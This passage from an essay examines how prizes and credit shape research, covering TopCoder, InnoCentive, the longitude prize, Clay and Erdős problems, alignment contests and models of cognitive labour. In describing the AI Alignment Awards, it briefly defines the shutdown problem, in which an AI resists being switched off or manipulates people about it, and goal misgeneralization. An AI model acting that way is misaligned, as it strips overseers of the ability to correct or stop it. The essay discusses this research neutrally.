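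The illustration probably understates the benefit of having many entrants, because it caps how good an entry can be. Suppose instead that quality has no upper limit and that an entry ten times as good is a hundred times as rare. The best of 197 independent entries would then be, on average, more than five times as good as the best of six. A sponsor that thinks the quality of ideas in its field follows this pattern should want many entrants, as long as they think differently.

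Both calculations assume that people try equally hard no matter how many rivals they have. Economists had long doubted this, since each extra rival lowers everyone else's chance of winning, and in some of their models the ideal number of contestants is two.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, tested both ideas on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve three problems in 75 minutes and software scores their answers. TopCoder split each event's entrants into "rooms" that competed separately on the same problems. Room sizes, mostly between 15 and 20, varied for reasons unrelated to the problems, such as entrants not showing up, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem. They had data on 9,661 such contests over 645 problems.

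Each extra rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from an average of 283. The effect on the winning score depended on the kind of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single domain, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard solution method. On these, each extra rival lowered the winning score by about 5.5 points. On the rest, which combined several domains, each extra rival raised the winning score by about 2.2 points.

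One of the mixed problems asked for the chance of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game. It drew on geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 programmers who opened it, 47 solved it, and one competitor later wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently". Extra entrants are useful on a problem like that because each one is likely to try something new.

The differences are small, and they come from adding at most five people to a room of 15 for little more than an hour. A sponsor can't use them to judge whether 200 entrants are better than 20 on a problem that takes months. Later work has also revised the idea that everyone tries less hard when there are more rivals. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an error in the theory and shows that experts may try harder in a larger field, because they expect to need a better entry to win. Boudreau,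 Lakhani and Menietti (2015) went back to TopCoder and found that the most skilled programmers did better against more rivals, while most others did worse.

### Whether the winners come from far away

Jeppesen and Lakhani also studied who wins. They surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions on InnoCentive and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own field on a seven-point scale. Each point farther from their field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%.

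In one case, four people won prizes for the same problem, finding a polymer that could deliver an ingredient in food. An aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist each used a different mechanism from their own field. In another, a company couldn't interpret a toxicology result, even with help from outside specialists, and a protein crystallographer explained it with methods routine in her field. Nearly three quarters of the winners said they had built at least partly on an existing solution, their own or someone else's, so the typical winner applied a known method to a problem where nobody had tried it.

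The effect of distance is weaker than retellings of the study tend to suggest. It rests on 39 winners and on self-ratings. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams, the result was no longer statistically significant. Most respondents also rated their problem as inside their field or near its edge, so "distant" here rarely means very distant. Anyone who felt too far from a problem to solve it probably would not have entered, so the study doesn't show how such people would have done.

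Women, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani treated as outsiders to the scientific establishment, were also more likely to win. They made up 11% of the people who submitted solutions and 15% of the winners, but only nine women won. Jeppesen and Lakhani also point out that women were less likely to enter, so those who did may have been more confident in their solutions, which is a simpler explanation than a fresh point of view.

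Differences between InnoCentive problems and alignment problems are another reason for caution in applying the result to alignment. A company that posts a problem on InnoCentive has usually tried its own field's methods already, so the methods left to try are mostly from other fields. With help from InnoCentive's staff, it has also written two or three pages on exactly what a solution must do. An alignment problem usually has neither a standard set of failed methods nor a specification that short.

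Money seems to matter less to entrants than one might expect. TopCoder's executives saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes, though winners also gained a public rating that employers such as Google looked at. On InnoCentive, people who had read a problem were less likely to submit a solution when the prize was larger, presumably because companies offered more for harder problems.

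### The longitude prize

Jeppesen and Lakhani introduce their subject with the eighteenth-century longitude prize, in which an unknown clockmaker solved a problem that Isaac Newton had thought only astronomy could solve. The full story is more complicated, and much of it concerns the judges.

A navigator in 1714 could find his latitude from the height of the sun but had no reliable way to find his longitude. That year Parliament offered £10,000 for a method accurate to one degree, £15,000 for two thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea". Parliament left the choice of method open and appointed commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge the results.

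One way to find longitude at sea is to carry a clock set to home time. The earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the difference between home time and local time shows how far east or west the ship has travelled, and a four-minute error puts the calculated position off by one degree. To earn the full £20,000, a clock could be wrong by at most two minutes after a voyage to the West Indies. Over six weeks, that allows an error of about three seconds a day, on a rolling ship and through large changes of temperature.

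The main alternative was the *lunar-distance method*, which uses the moon as the clock. The navigator measures the angle between the moon and a star, then looks up the home time at which the moon is predicted to be at that angle. This requires a clear sky, accurate tables and a long calculation, but no special clock.

John Harrison, a carpenter from Yorkshire, built three large sea clocks over about 30 years and then a watch about 13 centimetres across. His son took the watch to Jamaica in the winter of 1761–62, and by the Harrisons' reckoning it was five seconds slow on arrival. The Board wasn't satisfied, partly because nobody knew Jamaica's longitude well enough to check, and it ordered a second trial. It sent Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer who was promoting lunar distances, to determine the longitude of Barbados for that trial. The watch reached Barbados in 1764 with an error of about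 39 seconds, about a third of the error Parliament had allowed for the full prize.

In 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which gave him a seat on the Board. The same year Parliament changed the terms with a new act. Harrison could have half of the £20,000 if he explained the watch and handed over his clocks, and the other half only when other people could make timekeepers as good. He explained the watch and collected the first half. Maskelyne then tested it at Greenwich for ten months and reported that it couldn't be relied on, and Harrison accused him of bias. In 1773, when Harrison was 80 and had appealed to the king, Parliament granted him another £8,750. Counting the grants that had supported his work, he received about £23,000 over his lifetime, but the Board never awarded him the prize.

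The Board's demand for copies was reasonable in itself, since a navy can't depend on a watch that only one old man can make. Another watchmaker, Larcum Kendall, finished a copy in 1769, and James Cook praised it after using it on his second voyage. But Harrison learned of the demand only after his watch had met the published accuracy standard, and at least one of his judges preferred a rival method. The figures in the 1714 act protected him less than they seemed to, because someone still had to decide what counted as practicable and useful. ARC also changed its contest's settings between rounds, though it had warned entrants that it would.

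The lunar-distance method, which Maskelyne favoured, also worked. The Board paid £3,000 to the widow of Tobias Mayer, whose tables of the moon made the method practical, and navigators used it alongside clocks for decades. Harrison was an outsider only at first. By the late 1730s the Board was funding his experiments, and it continued to do so for more than 20 years. The prize is a better example of the benefit of leaving the method open than of outsiders beating experts.

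### The Poincaré conjecture

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. It avoided the kind of trouble Harrison had by choosing problems that already had exact statements. By late November 2026 it had officially declared one of them solved, the Poincaré conjecture.

Any loop of string on the surface of a ball can shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop through the hole of a doughnut can't. The sphere is the only finite, edgeless surface on which every loop can shrink this way. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether the same is true one dimension higher, that is, whether a finite three-dimensional space with no edge must be a three-dimensional sphere, however stretched, if every loop in it can shrink to a point.

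In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced a way to remove the stretching, called *Ricci flow*. It changes the distances in a space, which mathematicians record in an object called *g*, at a rate that depends on the curvature at each place:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial t}=-2\,\mathrm{Ric}(g)$$

The flow evens out curvature in roughly the way that heat spreads through a metal bar. A perfectly round three-dimensional sphere of radius *r₀* stays round and shrinks, with

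$$r(t)^2=r_0^2-4t$$

until it vanishes. Hamilton hoped to show that any space of Poincaré's kind would become round too, which would prove that it had been a sphere all along.

But the flow can break down before the space becomes round. In a space shaped like a dumbbell, the neck may pinch off while the two ends are still large. Hamilton's plan was to stop the flow just before the pinch, cut the neck, cap both ends and start again. To make this work, he needed to know every way a space could pinch, and he couldn't rule out one kind of pinch. He worked on the program for about 20 years.

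In three papers posted online in 2002 and 2003, the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman supplied the missing steps. He found a quantity that only increases during the flow and used it to rule out the kind of pinch that had stopped Hamilton. He then showed how to do the cutting so that only finitely many cuts are needed in any finite time. For the spaces Poincaré asked about, the process ends with nothing left, and tracing it backwards shows that the original space was a sphere.

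The Clay Mathematics Institute offered its prize for a problem, the Poincaré conjecture, but Perelman solved it by completing a named program, Hamilton's Ricci flow program, as an outside contributor. The million dollars doesn't explain why he did it, since he had started on the conjecture in the 1990s, before the prize existed.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules keep it out of most arguments about correctness. Nobody may submit a solution directly to the institute. It considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Perelman never sent his papers on the Poincaré conjecture to a journal, but several teams published detailed accounts of his proof, and Clay offered him the prize in March 2010.

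Perelman declined the Clay prize, as he had declined a Fields Medal in 2006. He said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own, but Clay hadn't offered Hamilton a share. Under Clay's rules, its advisers must consider whether a solution depends on earlier insights, and may include the person who had those insights in the award.

Some mathematicians dislike the prizes altogether. Anatoly Vershik called them show business, though he praised Clay's support for conferences and young researchers. Shing-Tung Yau objected to a foundation taking over fundamental questions and attaching its name to them. All seven problems were famous before 2000, and people now often call them the Millennium Prize Problems.

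Clay's process now looks slow compared with computer checking of proofs. The Lean community confirmed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but Clay's two-year waiting period prevents it from awarding the prize before late 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI posted a proposed solution to another of the seven problems, on whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, together with a machine-checked proof. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the money. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, repeated that the institute requires peer-reviewed publication. The two-year wait does give people time to understand a proof, beyond knowing that a computer has verified it, and to work out who deserves credit.

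### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind well over a thousand open problems. He offered small cash prizes for some of them, often less than the solver earned in a week. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, maintains a website that lists the problems and the known results on each. Many have short, exact statements, which makes them attractive for testing whether an AI system can do new mathematics.

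In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that already solved them. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Any long list of minor problems has this weakness, since nobody has checked carefully that each one is still open.

AI systems soon did better. One Erdős problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*¹⁺ᵟ for any positive *δ*. OpenAI shared a disproof in May 2026 and said, in a statement that Human Progress reprinted, that an unreleased model had produced it during testing. In *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, counts the result as a significant contribution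 that an AI system made on its own.

Most of the solutions are harder to assess. *Epoch AI's FrontierMath*, the introduction to an earlier set of open problems, pointed out that people often didn't know whether a solved Erdős problem had been important or how hard anyone had tried to solve it. A problem may have stayed open for 50 years because it was difficult or because nobody cared.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fixed test of 68 problems that Bloom chose for their significance. All were open as of August 2026 and had statements in Lean, so a computer could check any proof or disproof. Each AI model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human help. In the September run, models solved two of the 68.

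By the end of October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's (2026) results page. That count includes every solution by anyone, with or without AI, whatever it cost and however many attempts it took. Even so, it is a quarter of a list of significant open problems, solved in about two months. The training data of every model the group had tested by then ended before any of the problems were solved, so the models hadn't memorised the answers.

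Anyone with a capable model can work on an Erdős problem without knowing its history or caring about combinatorics, but choosing which problems are worth including still requires a mathematician.

### Two earlier alignment contests

Alignment had a prize contest before ELK's. In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano started the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded good recent work of any kind on alignment without naming a problem to solve. The AI Alignment Awards of 2022–23 named two problems. The table compares both prizes with ELK's and with prizes from outside the field.

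| Prize | What a winner had to produce | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude (1714) | A method of stated accuracy, practicable at sea | A board that included astronomers | Half the top prize to Harrison under revised terms |
| InnoCentive (2001–) | A solution that met a company's written criteria | The company, without knowing who had entered | 49 of 166 problems solved |
| Clay (2000) | A published proof that mathematicians accept | The institute, on its advisers' recommendation | One prize awarded, and declined |
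| AI Alignment Prize, first round (2017) | Good work on alignment | The organisers | Over 40 entries, six winners |
| ELK (2022) | A strategy that needed a new counterexample, or another useful idea | ARC | 197 proposals, 32 prizes |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) | Progress on either of two problems | A panel of alignment researchers | 118 entries, seven main prizes |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the AI Alignment Prize had received more than 40 entries in under two months, "much more than we dared to hope for". They raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000. The fourth round, at the end of 2018, was the last. The number of entries had fallen by about 30 by then, according to a comment on *Announcement*, the post that named that round's winners.

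That commenter had felt discouraged as early as the second round and suspected that beginners had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up. Another stopped bothering because the money seemed to go to people who would have done the work anyway. A third looked through the 16 awards and saw no winner whose main occupation was something other than this work.

One winner, Alexander Turner, corrected him. Turner had been researching molecule design and finishing his coursework when he won in the third round. In his spare time he had developed "whitelisting", which aims to prevent side effects by allowing an AI to make only approved kinds of changes. He said the core idea came to him within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 list that named side effects as a problem. He worked on it for five to ten hours a week, first for an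 internship application and then for a statistics project, and side effects later became one of his main research subjects. He seems to have started the work because of the named problem and won the prize afterwards.

The prize did prompt some work. Vanessa Kosoy, already an alignment researcher, thought she would otherwise have written up her research agenda much later, or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. The write-up was useful, but it described her own program. Another participant in the discussion concluded that beginners need small, steady rewards more than a chance at a large one. Someone else thought a year was too short to judge the prize, because people won't spend six months on an idea until they trust that the prize will still exist when they finish.

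The AI Alignment Awards offered prizes for work on two problems. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do the wrong thing in new situations. The *shutdown problem* is how to design a capable AI that will let people switch it off and won't manipulate them into or out of doing so. Open Philanthropy recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest. To make starting easier, the Awards let entrants begin with a 500-word essay. About ten undergraduate and graduate students did the first round of judging.

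According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, an entry on shutdown could propose an idea, define the problem more rigorously, or suggest a new way of thinking about it, and did not have to come close to solving it. Anyone who proposed an idea also had to explain how it dealt with the known difficulties and how it might fail, so entrants did some of the work that ARC's breaker did for ELK. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, including $11,000 for Thane Ruthenis's entry on goal misgeneralization, and $1,000 each for five honourable mentions.

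One critic welcomed the attention to corrigibility, which he said almost nobody was working on, but he considered the competition an essay contest and thought that calling it research might offend professional researchers. He also worried about how two of the senior judges, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, would treat a modest proposal from someone who disagreed with them, because he associated them with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution. Harrison had a similar complaint about Maskelyne, but he could cite a numerical standard set in an act of Parliament.

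The organisers agreed that precise criteria would be better, other things being equal, but replied that nobody had yet defined either problem well enough to write such criteria. They said the contest was meant to get more people thinking about the problems as they stood.

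## Who gets the credit, and whether originators keep others out

Researchers work for credit as well as money, because credit helps them get jobs, grants and collaborators. A researcher choosing whether to work on ELK or debate might reasonably ask who will get the credit if the work succeeds.

People can get credit for posing a problem, proposing a method or solving the problem. Hilbert's tenth problem is an unusually clear example of all three. Hilbert posed it, Davis, Putnam and Robinson worked out most of a method, and Matiyasevich completed the proof. Mathematicians still call the problem Hilbert's, and they call the resulting theorem MRDP, from the initials of the four people who proved it.

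The originator of a solution program gets credit for the method and often for the problem too, since many people first hear of the problem through the program. Others can get credit for improvements, especially those that acquire their own names, as prover-estimator debate did. Credit for solving is rarer, because people seldom finish a program. Even someone who does may want to share the credit, as Perelman did with Hamilton.

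Newcomers to a named problem can still earn credit for their own methods, but the originator can also benefit greatly. Nearly everyone who works on ELK has to cite ARC's report to explain the problem, whatever method they use, while a researcher who prefers amplification has little reason to cite the debate paper. A popular problem could therefore bring its originator more citations than a popular program.

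### Chemists who want a prize

Credit also affects which methods people try. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist using X-rays has the better chance. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, even though in the story only model building would have worked.

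Somebody in charge of all the chemists would assign a few of them to the less promising method. To work out how many, Kitcher gave each method a *return function*, *p(n)*, the chance that the method succeeds if *n* people work on it. The chance rises as people join but never exceeds some ceiling.

He then imagined a second group of chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it is equally likely to win, so each person's chance is *p(n)*/*n*. A good method with a crowd on it can offer worse odds than a poor method with nobody on it, and some of the chemists will switch. With *n* people on one method and *m* on the other, the split is stable if no one can improve their own odds by switching:

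$$\frac{p_1(n)}{n}\ge\frac{p_2(m+1)}{m+1},\qquad \frac{p_2(m)}{m}\ge\frac{p_1(n+1)}{n+1}$$

Kitcher showed that under some conditions these selfish chemists end up close to the split a planner would choose. They do best when adding people quickly improves each method's chance of success and neither method is much more promising than the other.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose that ten researchers choose between methods A and B. If *n* of them work on A and *m* on B, the chances of success are

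$$p_A=\frac{0.6n}{n+2},\qquad p_B=\frac{0.3m}{m+2}$$

The two methods succeed or fail independently, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*ᴀ)(1 − *p*ʙ). The people working on a successful method share one unit of credit equally. Each person working on A can therefore expect 0.6/(*n* + 2) units, and each person working on B can expect 0.3/(*m* + 2).

If all ten work on A, each expects 0.05 units. One who leaves to work on B alone expects 0.1, twice as much, and a second also gains by following. A third would do equally well on either method, so the group can settle at 8–2 or at 7–3. With a 7–3 split, the people on A expect 0.067 units each and would get 0.05 on B. The people on B expect 0.06 and would get the same on A, so nobody has a reason to move. The chance that at least one method succeeds is

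$$1-(1-0.467)(1-0.18)=0.563$$

which is the best that any split can do.

Now suppose only method A earns recognition, perhaps because the field has come to equate the problem with that program. All ten researchers join A, and the chance of success falls to 50%. The last three to join raise A's chance by about three percentage points, but working on B, they would have had an 18% chance of success.

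### Rewarding only the first to succeed

Scientists usually give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and someone who finishes a week late gets nothing. This is the *priority rule*. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the rule distributes scientists well among research programs, even though it looks wasteful, provided that a second success would bring society little extra benefit. An alternative he called Marge rewards people according to how much they add to their own project's chance of success. The priority rule attracts more people than Marge to the project with the better prospects.

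The ten researchers behave as he would expect. The table's row for the priority rule is based on the assumption that if both methods succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

| What earns credit | Stable split (A–B) | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful method, shared equally | 7–3 or 8–2 | 0.563 or 0.558 |
| Each person's addition to their method's chance (Marge) | 6–4 | 0.560 |
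| Only the method that succeeds first | 8–2 | 0.558 |
| Only method A | 10–0 | 0.500 |

The first three rules give almost the same result. In this example at least, whether work on B can earn any credit matters much more than how people divide the credit. That favours named problems, if people who name a problem give credit for every method.

Strevens's condition about second successes is easy to accept for a theorem, because one proof is usually enough. It is more doubtful in alignment, where a second safeguard that works in a different way might catch an AI system that the first one missed. In that case, a rule that gives no credit for the second safeguard is a bad rule.

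### When everyone should join one method

The example depends heavily on diminishing returns. The first person to work on A adds 20 percentage points to its chance of success, and the tenth adds less than one.

It also depends on whether the two methods succeed independently. If B could succeed only when A did too, three people on B would add nothing, and a 7–3 split would give 0.467, which is worse than putting everyone on A. Kitcher assumed that the two methods could never both succeed, to keep his algebra simple. In that case the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances, and the best split is 6–4, with a chance of 0.65. The researchers would still settle at 7–3 or 8–2, because their own expected credit hasn't changed.

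Concentration is better for very small groups. Two researchers have a 30% chance of success if they both work on A, but only 28% if they split up. Concentration is also better when a method needs many people before it can work at all. If B had no chance with fewer than eight people, the best split with at least eight on B would succeed 46.8% of the time, so it would be better for all ten to work on A.

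The problem is harder when a method needs a few people to start. Suppose B has no chance with fewer than three. A 7–3 split is still best, but if everyone begins on A, nobody will leave, because one person working on B alone can't succeed. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who changes methods and takes the graduate students along. A solution program with money can do the same, as ARIA did with its theory groups. If a program only names the problem and waits for volunteers, everyone might stay on A.

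### What scientists don't know about each other

Both models assume that scientists know how many people are working on each project and agree on each project's chances of success. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) questioned these assumptions in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one under the Marge scheme. Each scientist had a position on a map, where distance represented how hard it was to communicate, and could see only the choices of scientists within a certain radius.

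When everyone could see everyone else, the 500 scientists divided themselves much as the theory predicts. A radius of about 24 units was enough for that. At 12 units or less, most worked on the easier project, a serious misallocation for a group of that size. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. Disagreement about how hard the projects were caused less misallocation, putting between 1% and 12% of the scientists on the wrong project.

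Muldoon and Weisberg also doubted that a research project has an objective chance of success. Its assumptions are either sound or not, and chemists who believed in phlogiston were never going to explain combustion. The numbers in a return function are better understood as bets, which differ from person to person. Christiano and Soares would hardly have written down the same return function for ELK.

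The Shallow Review's counts are therefore more useful than they look, because they show researchers roughly where everybody else is working. Without them, people may join a popular program without realising how crowded it is. Strevens (2013) himself later examined how the priority rule could fail in this way. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) added that institutions inside and outside science, and not only individuals following incentives, affect how well work is divided.

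Another objection to Strevens's model is that it treats the scientific community as a single judge who rewards the first discoverer. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, point out that individual scientists give credit, usually to the person they first hear about. For example, the economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how segregated neighbourhoods form. James Sakoda had already published a more general version, which began in a dissertation 20 years earlier, but Schelling wrote a popular book and the model now has his name. In biology, one group of researchers noted that somebody had drawn "Mayr's distinction" decades before Ernst Mayr, but kept using the name.

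In Rubin and Schneider's model, people who are well placed in the social network get more credit than others, even if they are no more skilled and nobody is biased. EleutherAI's page on ELK fits this pattern, since it credits ARC but not the people who described the problem earlier. An outsider who solves a named problem could likewise lose credit to someone better known. Contests help a little, because the organiser publishes a list of winners.

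### What happens when eminent scientists die

A newcomer might also stay away from a field because it seems to belong to somebody. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for this effect in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying what happened to research fields after a leading figure died. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half had died by the age of 61.

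The economists took the papers that each scientist's laboratory had published in the five years before the scientist died. They used the related-articles tool in PubMed, a medical database, to find other work on the same topic by any author. This gave them 3,076 small subfields. For comparison, they built 31,142 more around papers by elite scientists who were still alive, choosing papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. The living scientists were also within five years of the dead ones in age.

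After a scientist died, the output of their former co-authors in the subfield fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number of papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the co-authors had written only about a ninth of the earlier papers, the rise made up for the fall within five years.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's competitors. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but used more recent ideas from elsewhere. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

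Few of the eminent scientists could have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on panels that review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were instead reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% when the dead scientist had more citations than the sample median, and by only about 4% otherwise.

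Surviving collaborators may also have kept people out. After the deaths of the most cited scientists, outsiders' output rose by about 14% if relatively few of the collaborators had served on grant panels, and didn't detectably rise if many had. Outsiders also seemed slower to enter subfields where researchers used similar ideas or wrote papers together, though those differences weren't statistically significant. The deaths provide a natural experiment for the overall rise, but the comparisons between subfields are only correlations.

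It isn't clear that the newcomers made science better off. They published no more in total than before, so they had moved from other subjects. Azoulay and colleagues also note that some gatekeeping may help a young field by letting people build on shared assumptions. Alignment is a young field, and Wentworth complained that it had too few shared assumptions.

The study is about eminent scientists, not named problems or programs. Azoulay and colleagues didn't sort the subfields by whether they had formed around a question or a method, so their results leave open the possibility that someone famous for posing problems deters as many outsiders as someone famous for championing a technique. They also warn against applying the results to fields with a different structure. ARC advertised for strangers and offered them prizes, which none of the scientists in the study is known to have done.

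ELK is a loose parallel, since ARC turned to other work after the contest and outsiders then ran most of the experiments under ELK's name. But language models were also improving quickly in those years, which gave outsiders more to experiment on.

### When the poser is also the judge

A named problem most reliably brings credit to people other than its originator when the originator only poses it. Hilbert didn't pay for solutions to his problems, and mathematicians didn't need his approval to accept one. ARC posed ELK, judged the proposals, paid the prizes and was looking for people to hire. A stranger could get credit for a method, but in practice that depended on ARC. Even when Dalrymple gave a quarter of his prize to Viteri, ARC had first decided that the idea deserved a prize. Most people also read about the winning entries in ARC's summary, so anyone who mentions the idea of a continuous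 reporter will probably cite that summary and not Marks's entry.

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, Team Puffi's score doesn't depend on whether ARC likes its method. But if an entrant's estimator eventually helps align a powerful model, people may well remember that as a success for ARC's program.

The people who run a program can give others credit by contract, as ARIA did when it assigned its theory groups a central part of the program to write, or by joint authorship, as in the debate program.

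### Evidence from alignment

There is no good evidence from alignment on whether problem names spread credit more widely than program names. Nobody appears to have published a count of authors or citations that compares the two. Outsiders have written notable papers on both ELK and debate, but these are well-known names, and a fair comparison would have to include names that nobody took up.

The count wouldn't be hard. Someone could list the problems and programs that alignment researchers named in a given period, then count the later papers on each whose authors had never worked or published with the originator. They would have to read the papers, because many authors cite the ELK report or the debate paper only as background. They would also need to record who paid for the work, since UK AISI has funded outsiders to work on both problems and programs.

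Comparing only the three names that Christiano helped coin would remove most of the effect of fame, but three names are too few to separate the effect of the kind of name from that of the prize money, the date and the idea's quality.
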